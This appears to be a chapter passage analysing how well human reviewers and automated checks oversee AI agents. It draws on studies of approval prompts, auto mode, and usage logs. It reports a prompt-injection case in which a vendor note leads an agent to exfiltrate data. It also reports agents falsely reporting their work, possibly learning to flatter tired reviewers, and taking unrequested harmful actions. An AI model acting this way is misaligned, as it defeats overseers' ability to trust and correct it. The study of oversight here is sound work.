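Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Jev Helps and Hurts*, tested Jev, a specialized model that picks from fixed options or returns a probability. They list ten decision points where such a model could replace the main, or "host", model, including whether to change the plan, what to look up next, whether the evidence is sufficient and whether a result is acceptable. They used six host models and three workflows: questions about documents, household tasks in ALFWorld, and spreadsheet editing. Not every decision point fits every workflow, and they tested only six of the ten individually.

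The same replacement could help one model and harm another. When Jev checked finished spreadsheets, GPT-5.4 mini's success rate rose, but the rate fell for each of the other five hosts. To separate the effect of Jev's judgment from that of adding a check at all, the researchers also had each host do the checking itself:

| Host, spreadsheet tasks | No added check | Host checks | Jev checks |
|---|---|---|---|
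| GPT-5.4 mini | 60.0% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 87.9% | 83.9% | 81.1% |

For GPT-5.4 mini, the extra step accounts for 4.6 points of the gain and Jev's judgment for only 1.8, which is five tasks out of 280. For GPT-6.1 Sol, more than half of the loss also came from the extra step. In one GPT-6.1 Sol task, Jev rejected cells that were blank on purpose, and the host filled them with "Keep". Without the middle column, a reader would attribute the whole change to Jev.

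The document questions show this more clearly. GPT-5.4 mini answered 20 of 133 correctly at first and 28 after the workflow recalculated answers with code. Adding a check by either model brought the total to 29.

A gain that comes from more information can also look like better judgment. In ALFWorld, Jev saw the whole history of a task, while the host normally saw only the last two steps. Showing GPT-5.4 mini the whole history raised its success rate from 72% to 80% without Jev, so 80% is the fair baseline for Jev.

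The effects of single replacements don't add up. Compared with that 80%, letting Jev choose where to search raised the success rate to 90%, while letting it choose what to do with a held object lowered it to 78%. With both replacements, the rate was 97%. A team that tested each point separately would have rejected the second replacement and missed the best combination. Other pairs interfered with each other. When Jev handled both the search and the decision to pick things up, it sometimes found the right object and then repeatedly declined to take it, and the success rate was 82%.

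One early choice changes all the situations that follow, and Wu and colleagues didn't compare Jev's decisions with the host's in identical situations. A higher success rate therefore doesn't show that Jev made more accurate decisions.

The refund shop could use this method to find out why missing limits lead to overpayments. It would run three versions of the system on copies of past claims: the current one, one in which the gathering agent must answer "is the file complete?" before it writes its note, and one in which the payments officer answers that question instead. If overpayments fall in the second version, the agent could recognize the gap, but the current system had no step that made it check. If they fall only in the third, the agent's judgment is at fault. If they fall in neither, the officer's answer is being lost or ignored at a later stage, and the shop should look there before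 buying a better model for the gathering stage.

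## What human reviewers catch

In the refund shop, the payments officer's answer to an approval prompt is the last safeguard before money leaves. She makes errors like every other part of the system, and an evaluator can measure them the same way, with cases whose right answers the evaluator already knows. She took six seconds to approve the coffee machine refund, a mistake that cost the shop $30, but one mistake is too little evidence to judge how good a check she is. The shop needs to know how often she stops faulty payments and how often she stops sound ones.

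### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

The catch rate is incomplete without the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound actions that a reviewer stops by mistake. In the earlier example, the officer caught 80% of the faulty payments but also refused 4 of the 90 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 4.4%.

To measure whether an officer can tell faulty payments from sound ones, we need both the share of faulty payments she refuses and the share of sound payments she refuses. An officer who refused four out of five payments at random would catch about 80% of the faulty ones, but would also refuse about 80% of the sound ones. An officer who approved everything would refuse no sound payments, but would miss every faulty one. Precision, the share of refused payments that are faulty, also reflects needless refusals, but it is hard to compare between tests because it changes with the share of all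 payments that are faulty.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to this problem. The theory describes a reviewer with two numbers. Her sensitivity, written d′, measures how well she tells faulty cases from sound ones. Her criterion is the amount of evidence she needs before she refuses. In the simplest version of the theory,

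d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the curve below it. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of 0. The officer's d′ is 0.84 − (−1.70), or about 2.5.

A change of criterion alone can greatly change the catch rate. If the officer kept the same d′ but refused payments only when she was nearly certain they were faulty, so that her false-alarm rate fell to 1%, she would catch 59% of the faulty payments. If she refused 20% of the sound payments, she would catch 96% of the faulty ones. A manager who saw only the catch rates might mistake this change in her willingness to refuse for a change in her judgment.

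### What the approval prompt shows

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates for people reviewing an agent's actions. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor, whom the user has approved. The request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file, much as "$180" looked fine to the officer.

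Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays. The d′ column follows from the published counts:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests stopped | Legitimate requests refused | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 54 of 120 (45%) | 10 of 120 (8%) | 1.26 | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 68 of 120 (57%) | 12 of 120 (10%) | 1.45 | 23 s |
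| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 81 of 120 (68%) | 15 of 120 (13%) | 1.60 | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 91 of 120 (76%) | 17 of 120 (14%) | 1.77 | 33 s |

The catch rate rose by 31 percentage points from the first display to the last, but reviewers also refused more legitimate requests. If d′ had stayed at the first display's 1.26, a false-alarm rate of 14% would have meant a catch rate of 57%. Extra caution could therefore account for about 12 of the 31 points, and the other 19 came from reviewers telling the requests apart better.

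Most of the improvement came from giving people the information in any form. The last display's advantage over the plain log is uncertain because the adjusted difference in unsafe approvals was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval that includes zero. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

Half the requests in this study were unsafe, and nobody would keep a system like that in use. If only 10 in 1,000 were unsafe, a reviewer working at the rates for the last display would stop seven or eight of them and refuse about 140 legitimate requests. Few people would keep refusing that often when almost all their refusals were mistakes.

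People also tend to miss things they rarely see. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a study of how radiologists search for cancers, cites a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. A realistic test of a reviewer therefore has to hide a few faults among many sound actions.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a test meant to compare people with auto mode, in which an automated check reviews a coding agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly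 dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reports that the check stopped 800 commands that a person approved, while people stopped 6 that the check allowed. These figures are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
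|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the check could stop a command, together they would stop 943, or 89.6%, which is only 0.6 percentage points more than the check would stop alone.

Part of the reason is that people and the check tended to miss the same commands, probably because some commands were harder for both to recognize. People stopped 14.6% of the commands that the check also stopped, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If their errors had been independent, people would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, instead of 6. As with agents that vote, a second reviewer adds less when its mistakes overlap with the first one's.

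The 89.6% total combines two separate sets of decisions. Nobody tested people who saw only what the check had let through. With fewer prompts, they might have read each one more carefully, but they might also have assumed that anything the check had passed was safe.

Anthropic did not publish a false-alarm rate for the testers, so we can't tell how well they could recognize danger. If they refused safe commands at the same 13.6% rate as dangerous ones, they were guessing. If they refused only 1% of safe commands, their d′ was 1.23, almost the same as for the reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' study who saw the short description and stopped 45% of unsafe requests. A low false-alarm rate is more likely, since Claude Code users approve about 97% of prompts in real use. The testers may therefore have missed dangerous commands as much because they were in the habit of approving as because they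 couldn't recognize the danger.

Reviewers may click "approve" without reading a prompt, or after reading it and deciding it is probably fine. The time spent on each prompt would help to distinguish these cases. Someone who approves a long command in half a second can't have read it, so a better explanation on the screen would make no difference.

The check's false-alarm rate matters too, because a program that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its own staff's work. It missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, mostly because it wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. These results come from an older version and different actions, so they can't be combined directly with the 89%, but they make it unlikely that the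 check succeeds by blocking nearly everything.

### Attention over a long session

Testers stopped the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's catch rate did not change with session length.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and fatigue is the obvious explanation but not the only one. Testers who had answered 50 prompts before the command appeared may have worked faster, given the agent more freedom or cared less about the prompts from the start. Anthropic doesn't explain how the experimenters chose when the command appeared. If they chose at random before the session began, this would be much less of a concern. Showing each person a dangerous command both early and late would also help, although the first might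 make them more alert to the second.

Laboratory research makes it plausible that reviewers really do lose attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention. Approving commands isn't a visual search, but a reviewer's mind could wander in a similar way during a long run of safe prompts.

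Even if reviewers had caught 17% of dangerous commands throughout, as they did early on, they would still have approved more than four in five. The decline during a session therefore explains only a small part of the overall failure.

The setting may have made the testers less careful than a company's own staff would be. They worked in a test environment where losing a file didn't matter to them, and some may have assumed that nothing there could do damage. But knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. All the planted faults were dangerous commands, visible in the text of the prompt. The officer knows refunds well, but the blank limit doesn't appear on her screen, so the 13.6% catch rate is not an estimate of hers.

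Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the result supported a change it wanted to make. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people to approve actions every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour. But he notes that the check would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks hidden in web pages and files. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The gap between 13.6% and 89.0% is hard to explain by bias alone, but an outside group should repeat the test with other faults and publish the false alarms.

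### When the process looks reasonable

A reviewer can miss the fault even with more time and a full record of the run. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft prototype in which people can edit plans and approve actions. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

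In the first study, participants saw the ordinary display, which showed the plan, a description of every action, summaries, screenshots and a live view of the browser. They ran several tasks at once, including one to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the youth price, a gap like the missing refund limit, and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer.

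The second study compared three ways to summarize a finished run:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A text with citations explained the answer and linked its claims to screenshots.
- A specification listed what the answer had to satisfy, whether the agent had met each requirement, and what it had assumed.

Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. They accepted 92%, 83% and 100% of correct answers, respectively. Each display had its own three questions, so easier questions could explain some of the differences. Participants took the longest to review the specification.

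Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed sensible. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they could have followed a similar one. But a sound plan can contain a badly executed step. A flowchart of the coffee machine claim would show "find order, open policy, recommend payment, pay", which is what a careful employee would do, but it wouldn't show that the limit in the policy was blank. A list of assumptions would show this if whoever or whatever wrote it had noticed the gap.

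Reviewers still found the process useful. Some caught errors by noticing that the agent had skipped a step they would have taken, and several felt lost when the specification gave them requirements without an account of the run. For the third study, the researchers therefore designed a display that kept the full trace and added a specification, with links from each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots.

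Each participant judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new display, half of them wrong. The paper gives average accuracy and confidence for each group of answers, from which the counts in the first two rows follow:

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
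| Average confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

People found errors faster with the new display, with a Hedges' g of −0.65. (Hedges' g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.) Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, or g = 0.18. The counts show that this gain came from participants rejecting fewer right answers, and that they caught no more errors.

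When reviewers missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer with the new display than with the ordinary trace (g = 0.85). With the ordinary trace, they were less confident after missing an error than after correctly approving an answer, so low confidence was a useful warning. With the new display, their confidence was about the same in both cases, so a company that sent doubtful approvals to a second person would lose much of the benefit.

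One possible cause is the green tick beside each completed requirement. The researchers labelled the requirements by hand but relied on the agent's trace, so a requirement got a tick even when the trace wrongly listed it as met. The shop could avoid this by having a separate program check that entry against the policy page before displaying a tick.

With 12 people per study, all these estimates are rough. The 95% interval for finding errors faster runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero, and the interval for confidence after a missed error runs from 0.01 to 1.88. Participants could also open a browser and redo the task, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't do this in daily life, so the 54% catch rate may be higher than reviewers would achieve in everyday use.

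### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

These experiments measure reviewers over about an hour. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the problem gets worse over months because "oversight degrades the overseer". They say the way companies design agents erodes the abilities people need to oversee them.

A person using an agent has to pursue her own goal while following what the agent is doing, foreseeing the consequences and answering its prompts. The agent also produces plans, messages and tool results faster than she can read them. Under this workload, she falls back on quick judgments, such as treating a fluent explanation as correct, and starts to approve the agent's requests out of habit.

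Meanwhile, the officer gets less practice at the work itself. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves human operators with the rare, difficult failures while taking away the daily practice that would prepare them. An officer who used to decide every refund herself knows that coffee machines have a lower limit than microwaves, but she may forget this after two years of clicking "approve".

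If a developer trains an agent using approvals as evidence that it did well, the agent may learn to produce whatever tired reviewers approve, such as confident summaries that leave out awkward details. Reviewers are then even less likely to scrutinize the agent's work, which makes their next round of approvals even less informative.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. The decline over a session that Anthropic reported fits the claim about fatigue, but Mitchell and colleagues, whose paper appeared the same month, don't rely on it. For the loss of skill, they cite two studies, neither of which involved people overseeing an agent. One was an observational study of endoscopists, who examine the bowel for growths, and it raised concern that their skills declined after exposure to AI. It can't rule out the effect of other changes at the same hospitals. The other study found lower brain connectivity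 in people who wrote essays with an LLM, which is not a direct measure of the ability to spot a faulty payment.

Mitchell and colleagues predict that agents trained on human approvals could learn to exploit tired reviewers. They cite research showing that people prefer models that flatter them, but they have no experiment in which an agent learned to do this, and their position paper reports no new data. The mechanism is still plausible enough that developers should independently check a sample of approvals before training on them.

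One objection is that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives the user results to evaluate, while an agent requests authorization for an action in the middle of a long plan. That difference is real, but it doesn't show whether people can learn the new task. Finding out would require a study that follows the same reviewers for months, tests them regularly on planted faults, and includes a comparison group that still does some of the work by hand.

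### Fewer and better-placed checks

If constant prompts exhaust people, a natural remedy is to ask less often and at better moments. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest setting limits within which an agent may act alone, letting people review related work in batches, and leaving checks that need no judgment to software. The disagreement is over whether such changes are enough, or whether reviewers also need breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI.

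Fewer prompts help only if people's attention improves by more than the filter loses:

share of faults that people stop = share that reaches them × catch rate

In Anthropic's experiment, reviewers saw every planted command and stopped 13.6% of them. If fewer prompts would have kept reviewers at their early catch rate of 17%, a filter would have to show them at least 80% of the dangerous commands for them to stop as many as before. For reviewers whose catch rate had fallen to 5%, the filter would need to show them only 29%. Cutting prompts is therefore much more attractive for a reviewer who answers hundreds a day than for one who answers ten.

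In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) noticed that people who find an error in a finished run typically trace it back, correct it and have the agent redo everything after it. Their method places checks during the run to minimize the expected time for these steps. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these checks to a single one at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. However, these gains may come partly from having more checks rather than from where they were placed, and the main results, which cover time and preference, don't show that people caught more errors.

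*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides evidence against simply reducing the number of approval prompts. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank records. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach, and the agent completed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

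Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. Their prompts fell from 18.0 to 10.9, but they blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Most of the harm came from actions people approved when asked, rather than from careless "allow" rules. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreach that reached them, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action individually.

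Yan's study doesn't show why the group with rules approved more. Setting the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The groups also weren't fully comparable, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with rules. Some of the overreach was arguably welcome, since most people in every group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. And 18 prompts are probably too few to cause the fatigue that fewer prompts would relieve.

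For a third group, a model decided which actions needed a prompt. It sent all seven cases of overreach to the user and cut the average number of prompts to 10. People in this group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, so removing eight routine prompts did not make them more vigilant. Removing them is still worthwhile because it saved users effort with little apparent loss.

The evidence better supports changing what the refund shop's prompt shows than changing how often it appears. Hossain and colleagues' reviewers stopped many more unsafe requests when they could see the user's instructions and the history of the action. They also took about twice as long, so the fuller prompt would be more practical if sound, routine claims no longer reached the officer. Claude Code users likewise reject a much larger share of an agent's plans than of its individual actions, though nobody knows how many of those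 plans were bad.

### Testing the shop's own reviewer

The shop could measure its officer's two rates by planting faulty claims in her queue and blocking the payment tool so that no money is sent. Airports already test screeners this way by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. Some planted claims should have a fault that she can see, such as a refund above a limit stated in the prompt. Others should have a fault that the prompt doesn't show, such as the blank policy page. If she catches the visible faults and misses the hidden ones, the shop needs a better prompt rather than a more attentive officer.

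The planted claims should be as rare as real faults and appear at random times, so that a difference between her morning and afternoon results isn't due to differences between the claims. The shop also has to count how many sound claims she refuses. Even then, a precise estimate takes a long time. If she catches 30 of 50 planted faults, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%.

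Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed faults as a signal that a reviewer needs a break, a different task or retraining. They warn that these records are a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start working to improve their scores. An officer who expects planted claims could protect her score by refusing anything unusual, which is another reason to record her false alarms.

Planting faults may not make a reviewer better at finding them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports seven attempts to help people notice rare targets. Only one raised the catch rate. It added short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback on their answers, but it also raised false alarms.

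## What records of deployed agents show

Usage records cover months of ordinary work in which a deleted file is a real loss, whereas experiments on human review last about an hour and the reviewer often knows she is being tested. Researchers can therefore use these records to measure how people's supervision changes with experience, and how often agents stop to ask questions on tasks where nobody has deliberately left a gap.

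Records lack the right answers, however. If the payments officer refuses 3% of payments over a year, the log contains her refusals but not the number of faulty payments. With f as the share of payments that are faulty,

share refused = f × catch rate + (1 − f) × false-alarm rate

and the log supplies only the left-hand side. An officer who catches every fault when 3% of payments are faulty has a refusal rate of 3%. So does an officer who refuses 3% at random.

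### Supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. The first came from interactive Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish. The second was a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Claude. Anthropic could examine these calls only one at a time. Claude classified the data because privacy rules kept staff from reading it.

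Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval, so that it never stopped for permission, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions did so in 5% of turns, and more experienced people in about 9%. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

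These two trends are compatible because a person who approves each action can refuse a bad one, so she seldom needs to interrupt. Once she lets the agent run freely, interrupting is her main way to stop it. But the shift to auto-approval probably doesn't explain the whole rise in interruptions. If sessions had equally many turns and the interruption rate in each mode stayed constant, moving from 20% to 40% auto-approval would raise the overall rate from 5% to 9% only if people interrupted 1% of turns under manual approval and 21% under auto-approval. A gap that wide seems unlikely. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks or may know better when to step in. Separate interruption rates for the two modes would help show whether other changes contributed.

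Anthropic plausibly concludes that people move from approving actions to monitoring the agent. But its curves include everyone who had signed up since September 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions within a few months was an unusually heavy user. These heavy users may have trusted the agent from the start, while people who disliked it may have left early. Comparing the first 50 sessions of accounts that reached 750 with their later sessions would show how much the same people changed. Claude Code also required manual approval by default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people discovering that they could change the setting.

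An interruption also isn't the same as a caught mistake. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions, and 500,000 turns that the agent ended itself, by their apparent reasons. The most common were:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
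| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

About a third of interruptions supplied context or a correction, and some of the rest were unrelated to errors. The records also don't include a count of the errors that nobody interrupted, so a higher interruption rate could mean that people were watching more closely or that the agents made more mistakes.

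### How often agents ask

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. Complex tasks presumably leave out more information, so an agent that noticed the same fraction of gaps on every task would also ask more often on complex ones. Tests with planted blockers can distinguish these explanations because the testers know what the agent should have asked.

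An independent set of records gives a less favourable impression. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) examined almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and found that coding agents "rarely stop to ask" for clarification. Both findings can be true. Users in this dataset interrupted in 4.5% of turns, so an agent that asked in 6% of turns would ask more often than users interrupted it and still ask rarely. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code, so product differences probably explain little of the contrast.

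Developers pushed back in another 45.7% of turns, mostly by sending a correction or reporting a failure after the agent had finished. This was ten times as common as interrupting, so a measure of oversight that counts only interruptions misses most corrections. The refund shop can learn only a limited amount from how programmers correct agents, because a developer can usually discard bad code before anyone uses it, while a correction made after the shop has paid $180 comes too late.

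Some dissatisfaction leaves no record. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, identified 16,118 breakdowns in 20,574 coding sessions. They counted a breakdown only when the developer objected in the chat, so they missed faults that the developer never noticed or fixed without commenting. Breakdowns became less common over time, but a growing share of them were false reports by agents about their own work. The true share may be higher, because a developer who believes a false report doesn't object to it.

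Later records suggest that watching an agent is becoming harder. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in interactive sessions there were working six hours for every employee hour by August 2026. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical staff half the working week. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports from the same research that agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person.

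A fall in human interventions could mean that agents make fewer mistakes or that people have less time to watch them. Anthropic's staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The rise in success favours the first explanation, although Claude itself judged whether its tasks succeeded.

### Refusing prompts and refusing plans

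In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people approve prompts by habit but scrutinize plans. Plans may also need changing more often than the actions in permission prompts do.

Under this second explanation, the same level of attention could produce both figures, as the formula for the share refused shows. A reviewer who catches 80% of faults and wrongly refuses 2% of sound proposals, whether she is reading prompts or plans, will refuse 3% of prompts if 1.3% of them are faulty. She will refuse 39% of plans if 47% of them need changing.

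It is plausible that nearly half of plans need changing. A plan shows the user whether the agent has understood her, and she may reject it just to continue the discussion. People in the roughly 400,000 sessions covered by Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) had firm views on plans and left most commands to the agent. They made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

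The same data lend some support to the other explanation. Each user message set off an average of about ten actions, so a person who approves actions one by one has far more prompts to read than a person who approves plans. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others.

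Both explanations are probably partly right. The planted-command experiment showed that people approve most prompts for dangerous commands, but nobody has run the equivalent test on plans. An evaluator could put the same fault, such as sending customer records to a public website, into a plan for some people and into a single prompt for others. If people caught it much more often in the plan, the form of the request would explain the difference.

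The 3% also excludes actions that no person was asked to approve. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and almost half of active command-line users had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands. People therefore refused less than 3% of all the agent's actions.

Later figures will be hard to compare with these because on 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, with its automated check, the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans. Before then, users had to choose to give up manual approval. Because users who have never opened the settings now give it up too, an increase in automatic approval no longer suggests that people trust the agent more.

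### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval and auto mode in real use. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 means damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.

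At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so several factors besides the automated check could explain the gap.

One is the flagging, because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. For example, each mode could have 100,000 sessions, with serious harm in 63 of them, all of which the software flags. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions in total and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes are equally safe. This could happen if attempts that auto mode blocks also trigger flags. The distortion could also run the other way and hide part of auto mode's advantage. The numbers of total and flagged sessions in each mode would show which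 way it runs, provided the software misses few harmful sessions.

Consent mainly limits who the result applies to. Banks may be unwilling to share their sessions, so the figures may not describe banks. Consent would distort the comparison if it affected the two groups differently, for example if the most careful manual reviewers were the least willing to share data.

The most serious problem is that users chose their own mode. Auto mode was optional at the time, and people may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Suppose that serious harm occurs in 14.1% of flagged sessions that touch live systems and in 1.1% of the others, whichever mode the user picks. If 40% of the manual sessions and 10% of the auto mode sessions touch live systems, the overall rates are again 6.3% and 2.4%. A fourfold difference in the kind of work is large but conceivable. The gap appeared at every severity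 level that Anthropic tested, which counts somewhat against this explanation, because a difference in work on live systems should matter most for severe harm. Users may also have chosen auto mode for long tasks, which give an agent more chances to do damage, and the comparison would then understate the benefit of auto mode.

Using a model as the grader adds another source of error. In Tang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 matched the experts' agreed label for the severity of damage in 64% of cases, while two human annotators agreed with each other in 71%. Anthropic's grader used a different scale for a different task, so it may have done better. If it made the same kinds of error in both modes, the main effect would be to make the difference between them harder to see. But it may also share weaknesses with the automated check. Most of the errors in an earlier version of that check came from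 treating something the user had said as permission. A grader that made the same mistake would record the resulting harm as requested and leave it out of the auto mode figure.

The result agrees with the planted-command experiment, but it is weak evidence that auto mode caused the difference. The change of default in August allows a better comparison because enterprise accounts stayed on the old default for a while. Anthropic could compare the change in serious harm per 1,000 sessions in those accounts with the change in accounts that switched. Assigning the default at random to new accounts would give even stronger evidence.

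### A person in the design

A study of workflow designs can cover many kinds of work because it doesn't need access to anyone's sessions. On n8n, an automation platform, people build workflows by connecting steps in a diagram, and the platform stores each workflow as a file. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examines 6,003 public n8n workflows that use an LLM. The study used a program to follow the connections from each LLM step for up to six steps and find any external action, such as sending an email, along with anything between the LLM step and that action.

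| What stands between the model and an external action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A person, on at least one path | 167 | 2.78% |
| Software checks or branches, but no person | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Nothing that the program recognized as a check | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| The program found no path to an external action | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| The program could not trace the LLM step | 372 | 6.20% |

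Many of these workflows have no traceable external action for a person to approve. Of the 4,268 that do, 3.9% have human approval.

The counting rules can overstate or understate human oversight. A workflow counts as having a person in between even if only one of its four paths requires approval. The program accepted only clear signs of approval, such as a dedicated approval step or the words "wait for approval", and ignored general terms like "review". It could also miss human control that needs no approval step. For example, one workflow in the study saves its email replies as drafts, so a person still decides whether to send them.

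The researchers checked 200 workflows by hand and found that the program had traced their paths correctly. At a rate of 2.78%, a random sample of that size would contain only five or six workflows with human approval. Even with no errors found among the other 194 or so, the true share could be about 1.5 percentage points higher, though it would still be small.

A design file can show that a workflow has a route from the model's output to an external action with no approval step, but not whether anyone runs the workflow or how often. Public templates include many tutorials and demonstrations, and a company that adapts one may add its own approvals. Companies also keep many of their production workflows private. The 2.78% figure therefore describes published workflows and shouldn't be read as an estimate of the share of real actions taken without human approval.

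Anthropic estimated that 73% of the tool calls in its sample had a person in the loop in some way. This differs so much from the n8n study's figure partly because the two studies counted different things. Anthropic counted tool calls, so a busy agent was counted many times. Nearly half of the calls were in software engineering, where a developer is often present in the conversation. The n8n study counted each design once and required a specific approval step. Anthropic's figure is also an upper limit, since Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

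When a design does include approval, the file can show what happens if nobody answers. In one n8n example, the workflow sends a request to a reviewer through Slack or email and has separate routes for approval, refusal and no reply. If the reviewer doesn't reply in time, the request goes to a manager. The refund shop could check its own design for such a route before any claims go through it.

The file doesn't record the quality of the approval. The shop's design has a payments officer between the recommendation and the payment, so the n8n program would count the design among the 2.78% even if she approved every claim without reading it.

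## Comparing two systems fairly

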